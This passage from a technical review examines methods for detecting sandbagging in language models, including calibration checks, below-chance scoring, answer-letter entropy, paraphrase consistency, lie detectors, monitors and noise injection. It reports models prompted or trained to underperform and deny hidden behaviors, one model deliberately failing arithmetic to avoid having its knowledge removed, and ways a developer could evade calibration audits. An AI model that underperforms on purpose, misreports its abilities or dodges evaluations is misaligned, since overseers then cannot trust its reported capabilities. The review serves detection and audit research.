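The starting model's confidence was more extreme than the averages suggest. On a test of common-sense reasoning, Xie and colleagues sorted the model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group, average confidence was 0.994, but only 52% of answers were right. After supervised fine-tuning, average confidence in the same group was 0.61, and 61% of answers were right. GRPO and DPO also lowered ECE somewhat, but Xie and colleagues attributed this to higher accuracy, since confidence remained close to 0 or 1.

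In other experiments, supervised fine-tuning made calibration worse. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) report in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that training on general instructions made several families of models overconfident on MMLU. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), standard supervised fine-tuning raised one model's Brier score by 14.7 points, and a gentler training method still raised it by 9.1 points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so higher is worse.

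The results probably differ because some researchers tested on data closer to the training data than others did. Xie and colleagues tested their models on the same seven tasks they had trained them on, and Nakkiran and colleagues' theory also covers only questions resembling the training data. Huang and colleagues trained on instructions and tested on exam questions. They suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse, and they cite a mathematical bound on calibration error for unfamiliar data that becomes looser as diversity falls. A looser bound allows worse calibration but does not guarantee it. Huang and colleagues had some success improving calibration with label smoothing, though it helped less in the smaller Llama models. Label smoothing trains the model to assign slightly less than 100% to each correct token and spreads the remainder over the other tokens.

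The amount of fine-tuning also affects how well confidence measures separate good answers from bad ones. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) scored several measures on this over successive passes through the fine-tuning data and found differences of up to 0.29 between one pass and the next. For comparison, on one question-answering test the score for average token probability rose from 0.06 before fine-tuning to 0.36 after one pass.

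Good calibration is therefore poor evidence that a model has not been fine-tuned. Xie and colleagues' best-calibrated model, with an ECE of 0.034, had been through reinforcement learning and then another 1,600 steps of fine-tuning. A developer hiding an ability could add a similar stage at the end of training. But training on correct answers would risk unlocking the ability, since Greenblatt and colleagues needed only a few demonstrations to unlock their models. Xie and colleagues did not test their method on a model with a hidden ability.

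Such a developer would be safer training the model's confidence separately from its answers. Ma and colleagues did this for honest reasons, having the model state a confidence after each answer and rewarding the two parts independently. The ECE of its stated confidence was 0.128, compared with 0.372 after ordinary GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised training on confidence targets before reinforcement learning improved the calibration of stated confidence across 16 benchmarks. Neither method requires the answers to be the best the model can give.

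### A model rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers

The training in all these experiments had an innocent purpose. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) came closer to a concealed intervention by rewarding a model for endorsing false answers, then checking whether this affected its confidence on other questions.

Sahoo used Qwen3-8B and 3,000 trivia questions. Each prompt suggested a wrong answer, taken from another question in the set, and asked the model whether it agreed. A response earned +1 for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing and +0.2 for doing neither, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". A keyword search sorted the responses into these three categories. Sahoo trained the model with GRPO for 750 steps, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. As a neutral control, Sahoo gave another copy one pass of supervised fine-tuning on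 the same questions with their correct answers.

All three models then answered 1,000 MMLU questions from five subjects. Sahoo used the probability of the chosen letter as the measure of confidence and sorted the answers into 11 bins of equal size.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE (95% interval) | Largest gap in any bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 55.6% | 0.097 (0.075–0.126) | 0.199 |
| Neutral control | 53.9% | 0.099 (0.081–0.130) | 0.213 |
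| Rewarded for agreeing | 54.9% | 0.103 (0.082–0.135) | 0.223 |

The rewarded model's ECE was 0.006 higher than the original's, with a p-value of 0.38. This means that randomly dividing the two models' pooled answers would produce a difference at least this large 38% of the time. The p-value against the neutral control was 0.41. The "collapse" in the title describes where Sahoo thinks the trend may lead with more training.

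A p-value of 0.38 does not show that the reward had no effect. It implies a standard error of about 0.007 for the difference, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.007 to a rise of about 0.02. Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting a true rise of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. A paired comparison might have needed fewer. All the models answered the same questions, but the shuffling ignored this, so differences in question difficulty added noise that pairing would have removed.

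More questions would not fix the study's other problems. Sahoo does not report how often the model agreed with wrong answers after training, so it is unclear how well the intervention worked, if it did. Before training, the model resisted the wrong suggestion in two of the three examples Sahoo checked. The trivia training included wrong suggestions, but Sahoo does not describe adding any to the MMLU test. If the model learned to give way only when a user proposes an answer, plain exam questions would not reveal it, much as a locked model's hidden ability does not appear without the password. Each condition also had only one training run, so the intervals reflect the choice of questions but not the variation between training runs.

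The neutral control does not isolate the effect of the reward either, because it was trained with supervised fine-tuning and the rewarded model with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can raise confidence even when it rewards correct answers, so a significant difference would still not have shown whether the reward for agreeing with falsehoods or reinforcement learning in general had caused it.

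Sahoo also tested whether the reward left a trace that would survive recalibration. Sahoo fitted a correction to each model's probabilities on 200 of the questions, then measured ECE on the other 800. ECE was 0.042 for the rewarded model and 0.037 for the neutral control, a difference Sahoo interprets as a lasting effect of the reward. This is weak evidence, because the original model without fine-tuning had the highest ECE, at 0.060, and the control had a higher ECE than the rewarded model when Sahoo fitted the correction on only 50 questions.

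The experiment makes it fairly clear that the intervention did not cause a large change in this model's calibration on this test. Given the uncertainty, ECE could have risen by perhaps 0.02, whereas instruction tuning raised it by an average of 0.131 in the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. The two research groups computed ECE differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A stronger intervention, or one that actually lowered the model's scores, might have a clearer effect on calibration.

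### False positives and the need for a matched control

Suppose an auditor flags any model whose ECE is above 0.103, the highest value among the six base models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' table. With the chat template, all six instruction-tuned versions exceed this threshold. If none of them is hiding anything, the false-positive rate is 100%. Raising the threshold to 0.25 would avoid flagging five of the six, but would also miss most models with modest tampering.

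Small tests inflate ECE, because chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy, and ECE counts every gap as an error. A perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of roughly 0.035 on 1,000 questions in 11 bins, and about 0.1 on 100 questions in 10 bins.

The wording of the prompt can also change measured calibration. The company Scale asked OpenAI's o3 to solve grade-school mathematics problems and state its confidence. When Scale also asked o3 to explain its confidence, the model's calibration error fell from 24% to 9%. Its accuracy did not change, and neither did the calibration error of the other models Scale tested.

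Ordinary fine-tuning can cause even a sudden drop in accuracy. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen model on the published solutions to a set of mathematics problems, its score on that kind of problem fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, because the solutions were written in a different style from the model's own. When they used correct solutions that the model had written itself, the score rose to 94.6%. An auditor who saw only the first result might suspect sandbagging.

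A fair comparison therefore needs a matched control model that starts from the same weights and gets the same kind and amount of training on the same questions, but without the concealment. For Sahoo's experiment, this would have been a second GRPO run with a reward unrelated to agreement. For a password-locked model, it could be a copy trained on the same prompts, passwords included, with good answers to all of them. The tester should give both models the same questions in the same template and compare them question by question. The tester also needs several training runs of each kind to measure how much calibration varies between runs without concealment, because that variation determines the false-positive rate.

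Researchers who build their own models can do all this, but an outside auditor usually has one finished model and no control to compare it with. The base model, if the developer has released it, is a poor substitute because the comparison would include the whole effect of instruction tuning. Saved copies from different stages of training, which OpenAI has said it may share with its outside assessors, would narrow the comparison to a single stage. But the auditor would still need to explain a jump in ECE at that stage, and only the developer can rerun the stage without the suspected concealment.

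## Tests that read answers and probabilities

An outside auditor who has no control model needs a test with its own baseline. On a multiple-choice exam, one baseline is the score expected from guessing, which depends only on the number of options. The auditor can also compare the model's answers before and after reordering the options or rewording the question. These tests don't change the weights, and most need only the model's text output.

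### Scoring worse than a guesser

When psychologists suspect a patient of faking memory loss, they can use a symptom validity test. In one such test, they show the patient a series of pictures, then present each one beside a new picture and ask which is familiar. A patient who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing, so one who gets far fewer right probably recognizes the pictures and is choosing the wrong ones on purpose.

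The same reasoning works for a language model. On 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses gets 25 right on average, and its chance of getting $k$ or fewer right is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.25^{\,i}\; 0.75^{\,100-i}$$

This is 6.3% for 18 right answers and 3.8% for 17, so at the usual 5% threshold a score of 17 or fewer is suspicious. Lowering the cutoff to 12 would reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.1%. Honest models that know something about the subject will usually score above 25, so they are even less likely to score at or below the cutoff. The exceptions are tests full of common misconceptions and tests whose makers kept only the questions that similar models got wrong.

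The test catches only models that often avoid the right answer. A model with a true accuracy of 10% would score 17 or lower about 99% of the time, but one with a true accuracy of 20% would do so only 27% of the time. The test cannot distinguish a model that hides its ability by guessing from one that guesses because it does not know the answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that below-chance scores are rare even among people who fake an impairment, so clinicians combine several tests.

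Cacioli tried the idea on three small models in a preregistered pilot study. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so a guesser would score 10%. One prompt told the model to underperform deliberately and to answer as if it were a much weaker model. To limit false alarms across the 12 combinations of model and subject, Cacioli required a p-value below 0.00083 in each, which meant a score of about 6% or lower.

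None of the 12 cells fell significantly below chance. The lowest score, 15.6% for Llama-3-8B in law, was still above chance.

| Model | Honest prompt | Prompt to underperform | Prompt to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 43% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 26% | 21% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42% | 39% | 5% |

These are averages over the four subjects. The instruction to underperform had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same letter as before on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Yet both could avoid right answers when Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct. Qwen's score in economics then fell to 2.4%. According to Cacioli, these low scores would pass the corrected threshold, but each covers only about 167 questions, and with so few, only the four scores at 3% or below pass.

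The wording of the main prompt may explain much of the null result. A model that followed the instruction and perfectly imitated a much weaker model would have passed the test, because the weaker model would guess, and guessing doesn't produce below-chance scores. Larger models can fail the test, as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did when Gan and colleagues told them to score very low.

### Which letters a model picks

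Llama followed the instruction to underperform mostly by favoring certain answer letters. In the pilot, it chose E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy was 33 percentage points higher with the prompt to underperform than with the honest prompt.

The pilot always presented the options in their original order, so the clustering might have come from the way the questions were written. Cacioli checked this in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*. The same three models answered the same 2,000 questions with the ten options in their original order and again with the options rotated by a random number of places. They did this under both an honest prompt and a prompt to underperform, for 24,000 answers in total.

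Cacioli measured the clustering by normalized entropy, which is the entropy of the letters a model chose across all its answers, divided by the largest possible value. For ten letters, that value is $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Normalized entropy is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. It can be calculated from the chosen letters alone, unlike the entropy of a model's probabilities on a single question.

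Llama's normalized entropy was 0.972 with the honest prompt and 0.681 with the prompt to underperform. The published shares for the three letters it chose most often allow a rough check of the 0.681 figure.

| Letter | Share $p$ | $-p \log_2 p$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| F | 0.172 | 0.437 |
| G | 0.121 | 0.369 |
| Other seven, if equal | 0.195 in total | 1.007 in total |
| Sum | 1 | 2.307 |

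Dividing 2.307 by 3.32 gives 0.695, the highest value possible with these shares, because entropy is greatest when the remainder is split equally. The reported 0.681 is slightly lower, as expected if Llama used the other seven letters unevenly. A normalized entropy of 0.681 is equivalent to choosing equally among 4.8 letters, and 0.972 is equivalent to choosing equally among 9.4. Chance cannot explain the drop, since a model that picked letters uniformly at random would typically score about 0.999 over 2,000 answers and about 0.96 over only 50.

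Rotating the options hardly changed how often each letter was chosen. Llama chose E for 49.9% of the rotated questions, although E now had a different answer beside it. When the right answer was E, Llama got 72.1% of questions right, compared with 38.0% overall under the honest prompt. When the right answer was A, Llama got 4.3% right.

Cacioli's main preregistered test gave an ambiguous result. It compared Llama's answers to each question before and after the answer options were rotated among the letters. The test required Llama to choose the same letter both times on more than half of the questions. Llama kept the letter on 37.3%, chose the same answer text under its new letter on 19.7%, and did neither on 43.0%. In a repeat with random sampling, it kept the letter on only 18.1%.

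Cacioli concludes that the 50% threshold was badly chosen, and the published letter shares support this. If Llama had ignored the questions and drawn letters at random in those shares, its two letters for a question would have matched about 31% of the time, and its two answer texts about 8%. Both observed figures are higher, so Llama was not just drawing letters at random. The content of the options still influenced its answers, which fits its score of 21.7%, about twice the guessing rate.

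Only Llama complied with the prompt to underperform, so the evidence comes from one model. With that prompt, Qwen's entropy was 0.974 and Phi's was 0.983, almost the same as with the honest prompt. The size of Llama's drop is also uncertain, because its entropy had fallen only to 0.793 in the pilot, which used the same questions. Cacioli does not explain the difference.

In addition, the underperformance came from a prompt and not from training, though the add-on that Gan and colleagues trained also favored one letter.

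Nobody has measured the false-positive rate. Honest models also favor some letters; in the pilot, Phi chose J for 18.8% of its answers with the honest prompt. Cacioli warns that other high-pressure prompts might also make a model's letters cluster without sandbagging. An auditor who finds a normalized entropy of 0.681 would therefore need to know how often honest models of similar ability score that low. A low value is worth investigating, but a locked model that copied a weaker model's letter shares would have the weaker model's entropy, so a high value offers little reassurance.

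### Unlikely patterns of right and wrong answers

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the person-fit test, described earlier, to look for patterns of refusals that are unlikely given a model's overall level. At a false-positive rate of 10%, measured on 171 ordinary models, the test flagged 28 of 31 runs in which the model became more cautious only on one category of request, and 29 of 30 in which a trigger phrase set off the change. When the model became more cautious on every request, the test flagged only 11 of 31 runs.

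The likelihood ratio is therefore about 9 for selective changes and 3.5 for uniform ones. Adding a comparison with an earlier estimate of the same model's ability raised the share of runs caught to 94–97% in every condition. But if an auditor flags a model when either test is positive, false alarms from both tests count, so the combined false-positive rate is at least 10% and probably higher.

The 10% rate is an average, and it may be higher for weak models. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a similar test to medical questions and found more anomalous patterns where a model's ability was low. Many of these models had correctly answered at least three questions that fewer than 20% of models got right. Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, and a weak model has more chances to make them. This is a serious problem for an auditor checking whether a low score is genuine,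 because the test may flag honest models with low scores most often.

The order of the scores might also be informative. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, imagine an agent that goes through 50 tasks and earns a danger score on each. The evaluators shut the agent down if its running total reaches a limit, and otherwise release it to act freely. The agent's best strategy is often to hold back. In one simulation with a limit of 1,000 points, the agent chose its most dangerous action, worth 78 points on average, for the first five to ten tasks and then mixed in safer actions. With a limit of 200, it held back sooner.

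An agent that lacked the ability would have no reason to change its behavior as its total score rose. Dyer and colleagues built a statistical test to distinguish the two cases from the sequence of scores, but they tried it only on simulated agents. It would be difficult to apply to language models because evaluators often ask each question in a new conversation, as Cacioli did, so the model has no running total to react to.

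### Asking the same question in other words

*Same Question, Different Lies* (2026), by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, introduces cross-context consistency (C³), a method that looks for inconsistency directly. It assumes that a model that does not understand a topic should be confused in much the same way however the tester phrases the question, whereas a model feigning ignorance has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices may be inconsistent.

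In its simple version, C³ works as follows. The tester writes several paraphrases of each question and collects the model's answers. Another program converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar lists. The tester measures how far apart the embeddings are by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The score is the average distance. If $v_{ja}$ is the embedding of the answer to wording $a$ of question $j$, and the tester compares every pair of the $K$ wordings for each of $J$ questions, it is

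$$S = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{a<b} \bigl(1 - \cos(v_{ja}, v_{jb})\bigr)$$

For example, if three answers to one question have pairwise distances of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.60, that question contributes their average, about 0.28. A high average over all the questions suggests sandbagging. The method doesn't need examples of sandbagging to learn from or access to probabilities or weights. Someone still has to choose a threshold, which requires knowing how benign models score.

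Lin and colleagues tested C³ on models that they had prompted or fine-tuned to underperform, and it still gave a signal where other text-only methods failed. In a companion study, *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, they report 67% recall (the true-positive rate) at a 5% false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio is 13.4, so if these rates apply to whole models, a flag raises a 1% prior probability of tampering to about 12%. A clean result is less informative. If two models in five are sandbagging, a pass lowers the probability that a given model is sandbagging from 40% to 19%, because C³ misses a third of sandbagging models.

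The assumption that real ignorance is stable is questionable. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) presents a different method with almost the same name, C3, which compares a model's answers in the original context and in altered ones. In tests of 16 models on six benchmarks, stable answers tended to be correct. Honest mistakes should therefore be less stable than honest correct answers, so a benign model that knows little might look inconsistent. A fair test of C³ has to include benign models that score as badly as the suspected ones.

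The four-option models described earlier show a further difficulty. If a model draws each answer at random from its probabilities $p_i$, and rewording the question does not change those probabilities, the chance that two answers agree is $\sum_i p_i^2$.

| Model | Chance that two answers agree |
|---|---|
| Honest weak model | 0.28 |
| Lock trained on random answers | 0.25 |
| Lock trained on wrong answers, picked at random | 0.32 |
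| Lock trained on wrong answers, one decoy each | 0.88 |

The random-answer lock is only slightly less consistent than the honest model, and the lock with a fixed decoy is far more consistent. C³ can catch such locks only if rewording changes a locked model's answers more than an honest model's. This may well happen when a model reasons about how to appear weak, but it is less likely when training has given the model a habit, such as always choosing E.

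A related check varies whether a question looks like part of a test. *Playing Dumb* tested leading models on formal and casual versions of biosecurity questions, with system prompts instructing them to sandbag. Accuracy differed by more than 50% between versions. The comparison is easy to make, but it works only if the underperformance depends on the style of the question. A password-locked model, for example, would score badly on both versions if neither contained the password.

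### Detectors that learn to recognize the model

Another approach is to train a classifier on examples of honest and deceptive text. The classifier estimates from an answer's embedding how likely the answer is to be deceptive. Lin and colleagues found that such detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models (95% interval 82% to 94%). When they compared honest and sandbagging text from the same model, the detectors caught 2% (0% to 8%), less than the 5% expected from flagging 5% of texts at random.

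The detectors had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. If most of the honest examples come from one model and most of the deceptive ones from another, a classifier can do well by learning the second model's style. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by giving the detectors only honest text from two different models, which the detectors still separated accurately.

They found a similar problem with trusted monitoring, in which a model the developers trust reads another model's answers and rates how suspicious they are. Wrong answers tended to get higher suspicion ratings, with a correlation of −0.66 between suspicion and correctness. Such a monitor cannot reliably tell sandbagging from weakness, because both produce wrong answers.

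Lin and colleagues recommend that researchers compare honest and sandbagging text from the same model, control for whether the answers are right, and check that the detector does not distinguish one model's honest text from another's. These checks serve the same purpose as a matched control in fine-tuning experiments. A high detection rate measured without them could fall almost to zero once they are applied, as the 89% rate did.

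### Reading yes-or-no probabilities

A tester who can see token probabilities can look for signs of lying that do not show in the text. One method asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions on unrelated subjects after it gives an answer. For each question, the tester records the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". A classifier then learns which patterns in these 50 numbers tend to follow a lie.

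In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared this classifier's performance on prompted and trained lies. For the prompted lies, they used trivia questions that the models could answer correctly, with system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. For the trained lies, they made 13 models by fine-tuning two Qwen models to have hidden behaviors of seven kinds and to deny them. One of these behaviors was to do badly on mathematics questions in English but answer normally in other languages. The test questions were about the hidden behavior itself, so the classifier had to detect false denials rather than wrong answers to mathematics questions.

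Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly passes, so 0.5 is chance level. The classifier's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.50 on trained ones. Its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.62, so the probabilities still contained a little information about lying. But the classifier did not separate lies from honest replies at the team's threshold, which was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

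Training was probably not the only cause, because the classifier was also near chance when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt, without fine-tuning, to make models hide a belief about the user's gender. The classifier may have failed to carry over from lies about facts to lies about the model's own behavior. The best detector was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the models' written reasoning and reached 0.82. That score is inflated because the team kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

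In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found that a check on answer probabilities missed a model fine-tuned to underperform. They also found that classifiers based on internal activity wrongly flagged harmless fine-tuned models.

Lie detectors may also be the wrong tool for many locked models. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. Training can teach a model to give a wrong answer without believing it is wrong, and they think most password-locked models may be like this. Taylor and colleagues similarly said that their own locked models probably did not represent themselves as sandbagging. A lie detector may find no signs of lying in such a model, even if the model conceals a dangerous ability.

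## Tests that add random noise to the weights

An auditor who is allowed to change a model's weights can add small random numbers to them and see whether the score goes up. This test, called noise injection, is based on the idea that a habit of underperforming is more fragile than the ability it hides. The ability usually comes from long training on a large body of text, while the habit comes from a little fine-tuning at the end. A moderate amount of noise might therefore disrupt the habit but leave much of the ability, so that the score rises before it falls. The score of a model without this habit should only fall.

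The test doesn't require the model to represent its wrong answers as lies, so it might work on locked models that a lie detector would miss. Unlike fine-tuning, it also needs no correct demonstrations, only questions that the auditor can score.

### How the test works

In the version of their study published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Tice and colleagues drew a random number for every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. They raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, drew new numbers at each step, and scored each noisy version of the model on the same questions. Above 0.01, the models became incoherent. Five sweeps gave about 500 noisy versions. The improvement ratio is

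$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score of any noisy version. A model that goes from 30% to 45% has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio cannot fall below 1, because the sweep includes the model without noise.

An auditor would need to try many noise levels, because the most effective level ranged from 0.0004 for one model to 0.0052 for another. For some of the models, the team added the noise through a small add-on to the weights, which runs faster than adding it directly. Their formula for matching the strength of the two kinds of noise includes an assumption about scale, but both kinds gave similar results when the team compared them on one model.

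### Prompted, locked and incentive-driven models

Tice and colleagues tested models that underperformed for three different reasons. Some of their results are below. AI2 is a set of grade-school science questions, GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and WMDP covers knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems.

| Reason for underperforming | Model and test | Ratio when honest | Ratio when underperforming |
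|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Llama-3-8B, WMDP | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| Prompt | Mistral-7B, MMLU | 1.055 | 1.521 |
| Prompt | Phi-3-medium, AI2 | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Prompt | Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 1.026 | 1.564 |
| Password lock | Deepseek-7B, GSM8K | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Password lock | Mistral-7B, WMDP | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Incentive | Mistral Large, GSM8K | 1.075 | 1.515 |

When models were prompted to underperform, the ratio was higher for the underperforming model than for the honest one in all 21 combinations of model and test. The lowest average ratio for an underperforming model was 1.178, and the highest for an honest one was 1.143. But the noise may have made the models worse at following the instruction to fail. An auditor who controls the prompt could delete that instruction, so these results are more useful for checking the method than for predicting how well it would work in an audit.

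The locked models are closer to what an auditor might face. In one of them, Greenblatt and colleagues' Deepseek mathematics model, noise never raised the score when the password was given. The average ratio without the password was 5.0, with a standard error of 1.67. If that average comes from five tests, like the team's other averages, the standard deviation between tests was about 3.7, so a single test could have given a very different figure. For the locked Mistral model, the team tested noise levels only up to 0.001.

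In the third case, the system prompt instructed Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion weights, to do its best rather than to fail. The model then received a developer's note saying that if it scored above 5% in arithmetic, the developers would withhold it and remove its knowledge of the subject. Without added noise, the model answered 66.6% of 30 problems correctly, while two noisy versions answered all 30 correctly. In the control condition, where the note penalized low scores instead, the ratio was only 1.075.

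Even without noise, the model returned to full performance when the team removed a phrase telling it that its answers were being monitored. Its written reasoning also explained why it would answer incorrectly, so anyone who read it would have found the problem without a noise test. The reasoning of the two perfect versions did not mention the incentive. The noise may have made the model overlook the note instead of breaking some mechanism for hiding ability.

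Tice and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate honest from underperforming models using only the improvement ratio. On models they had left out of its training data, its accuracy averaged 96.2%, with each model weighted equally. Pooling the 206 individual results gives about 95%, or roughly 11 errors. With one noise sweep instead of five, accuracy was about 85%.

The team does not report a false-positive rate. About half of the 206 results came from honest models, so the rate could be between 0% and 11%. The classifier made about five of its errors on Llama-3-8B, and the team thinks these were probably false positives in mathematics. If so, those errors alone would put the rate near 5%.

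These honest results all came from capable models given an honest prompt, a harmless incentive or the password. None came from a model that scored badly because it lacked the ability, which is the case an auditor most needs to rule out. Tice and colleagues argue that the gains are distinctive enough to need no comparison with an honest model. But the underperforming models in their experiments also started with lower scores, which can raise the ratio on their own.

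### Low starting scores and lucky runs

Phi-3-medium's best score with noise was 10.286 times its score without noise. Since no score can exceed 100%, it must have scored below 10% without noise. It had been prompted to get the vast majority of questions wrong. On four-option questions, noise that destroyed all its knowledge and left it guessing would raise its score to about 25%. The same ratio could therefore come from a rise from 2.4% to 25%, which requires no ability, or from 9% to 93%, which requires a great deal. An auditor should compare the best score itself with the score expected from guessing.

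The second problem is that the best of many runs is partly the luckiest. Suppose an honest model has a true accuracy of 50% on 100 questions, and noise changes which ones it gets right but not how many it gets right on average. If every answer in every run is independent, the number right, $X$, has a standard deviation of 5. The chance that the best of 500 runs has at least $k$ right is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - P(X \ge k)\bigr)^{500}$$

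The probability that a single run gets at least 65 right, $P(X \ge 65)$, is about 0.0018, so the chance that at least one of the 500 runs does so is about 59%. The chance that at least one run gets 66 or more right is about 36%. The best run would therefore typically score about 65%, an improvement ratio of 1.3 for a model with no hidden ability.

The same calculation for other accuracies shows how much the starting score matters.

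| True accuracy | Typical best of 500 independent runs | Improvement ratio from luck | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 2.0 | 10 |
| 25% | 39% | 1.6 | 4 |
| 50% | 65% | 1.3 | 2 |
| 75% | 87% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 98% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

An honest but weak model with a true accuracy of 10% could double its score by luck, while a strong one at 90% has almost no room to improve. A fixed threshold on the ratio will therefore tend to flag weak models. The table also assumes that the score without noise equals the true accuracy. If that score is low by chance, the ratio will be even higher.

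In practice luck matters less than this, because every run uses the same questions and a slightly noisy model is likely to change its answer only when two options are nearly tied. Suppose the model always gets 40 of the 100 questions right, always gets 40 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. The standard deviation of its score falls from 5 to about 2.2, and the best of 500 runs typically gets 56 or 57 right, for a ratio of about 1.13. Strong noise also damages the model, so many of the 500 runs have almost no chance of being the best. The honest models that Tice and colleagues tested had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, which is consistent with this smaller effect.

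Luck doesn't explain the result for Mistral Large. If each run had a true accuracy of two-thirds, the best of 500 independent runs on 30 questions would typically get 27 right. The team saw two perfect runs, when the chance of even one would be roughly 1 in 400.

To remove the effect of luck, the auditor can choose the best noisy version on one set of questions and score it on another. For example, one noisy version of the honest 50% model scored 65% on the first 100 questions. If its true accuracy is 50%, it would get 59 or more of 100 new questions right only about 4% of the time. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on 18 models. For each model, the researchers made 300 noisy versions and kept the 20 with the best scores. On new GSM8K problems, only about a fifth of the chosen versions still beat the original model on average.

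### Honest models that improve under noise

The noisy versions that did hold up are also a problem, because nobody had trained these models to hide anything. Tice and colleagues assumed that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is already showing its true ability. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Gan and Isola added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, well within Tice and colleagues' range, to ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Noise raised scores more often in larger models. A noisy version that did better on one task often did worse on others.

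They also built a training method around this finding. It tries thousands of noisy versions of the model, keeps the best and combines their answers by vote. The largest gain was on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 10.8% to 63.6%. That ratio of 5.9 is higher than the 5.0 for the locked Deepseek model. Voting contributed to the gain, so the two ratios aren't quite comparable, but the result does show that an honest model can have a large ratio when its starting score is low.

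Gan and Isola think small changes to a large model's weights can reach many specialized versions of it, though they acknowledge that some of the gains come from better formatting of answers. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing the weights. They added fixed random amounts to the model's logits, then selected and combined the best versions in the same way. This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score on the MATH-500 mathematics test from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they added noise to the weights. Their simpler explanation is that most of the gains come from producing varied answers, selecting the versions that do well and voting.

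Dufour and colleagues also show mathematically that small changes to the weights act mainly by shifting the logits, which could explain how noise unlocks some models. For example, the add-on that lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score mostly raised the logit for the letter D. Random noise that lowered that logit could restore some of the right answers. It could also raise the score of an honest model with a harmless preference for D, so an auditor would see a gain in both cases.

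An honest model may improve under noise because of luck, formatting or a bias toward certain answers. Testing the chosen noisy version on new questions removes only the luck. The auditor would need matched controls with similar starting scores to measure the other effects.

### Two larger locked models

Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, tried noise injection on Cedar and Oak, two locked models with 70 billion weights. They did this after their auditing game, when they already knew which tasks each model underperformed on. They added the noise through a small add-on, as Tice and colleagues had for some models. They first checked the method on models prompted to underperform, which typically had ratios of about 2, so the method seemed to work.

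The effect was much smaller on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the model was underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where it was performing well. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the ratios varied widely, with reported spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. These are probably standard deviations, because the difference would be far from significant if they were standard errors. Noise often raised scores with the password too, but usually by less.

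An auditor could flag any ratio above 1.143, the highest average that Tice and colleagues found for an honest model. If Taylor and colleagues' ratios follow normal distributions with those standard deviations, this test catches about 34% of underperformance cases and wrongly flags about 8% of the others. The likelihood ratio is about 4, so a flag raises a 1% prior probability of underperformance to only about 4%. The calculation is rough, and the cases without underperformance come from two models that did underperform elsewhere or without a password, not from untampered models.

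Part of the gap between the studies comes from the starting scores. Deepseek could reach a ratio of 5.0 only because its score without noise was very low. Cedar and Oak lost less of their performance when locked, so even a full recovery would have given them modest ratios. The table shows this for the tasks on which Taylor and colleagues list them as underperforming.

| Model and task | Score without password | Score with password | Ratio if noise restored all of it |
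|---|---|---|---|
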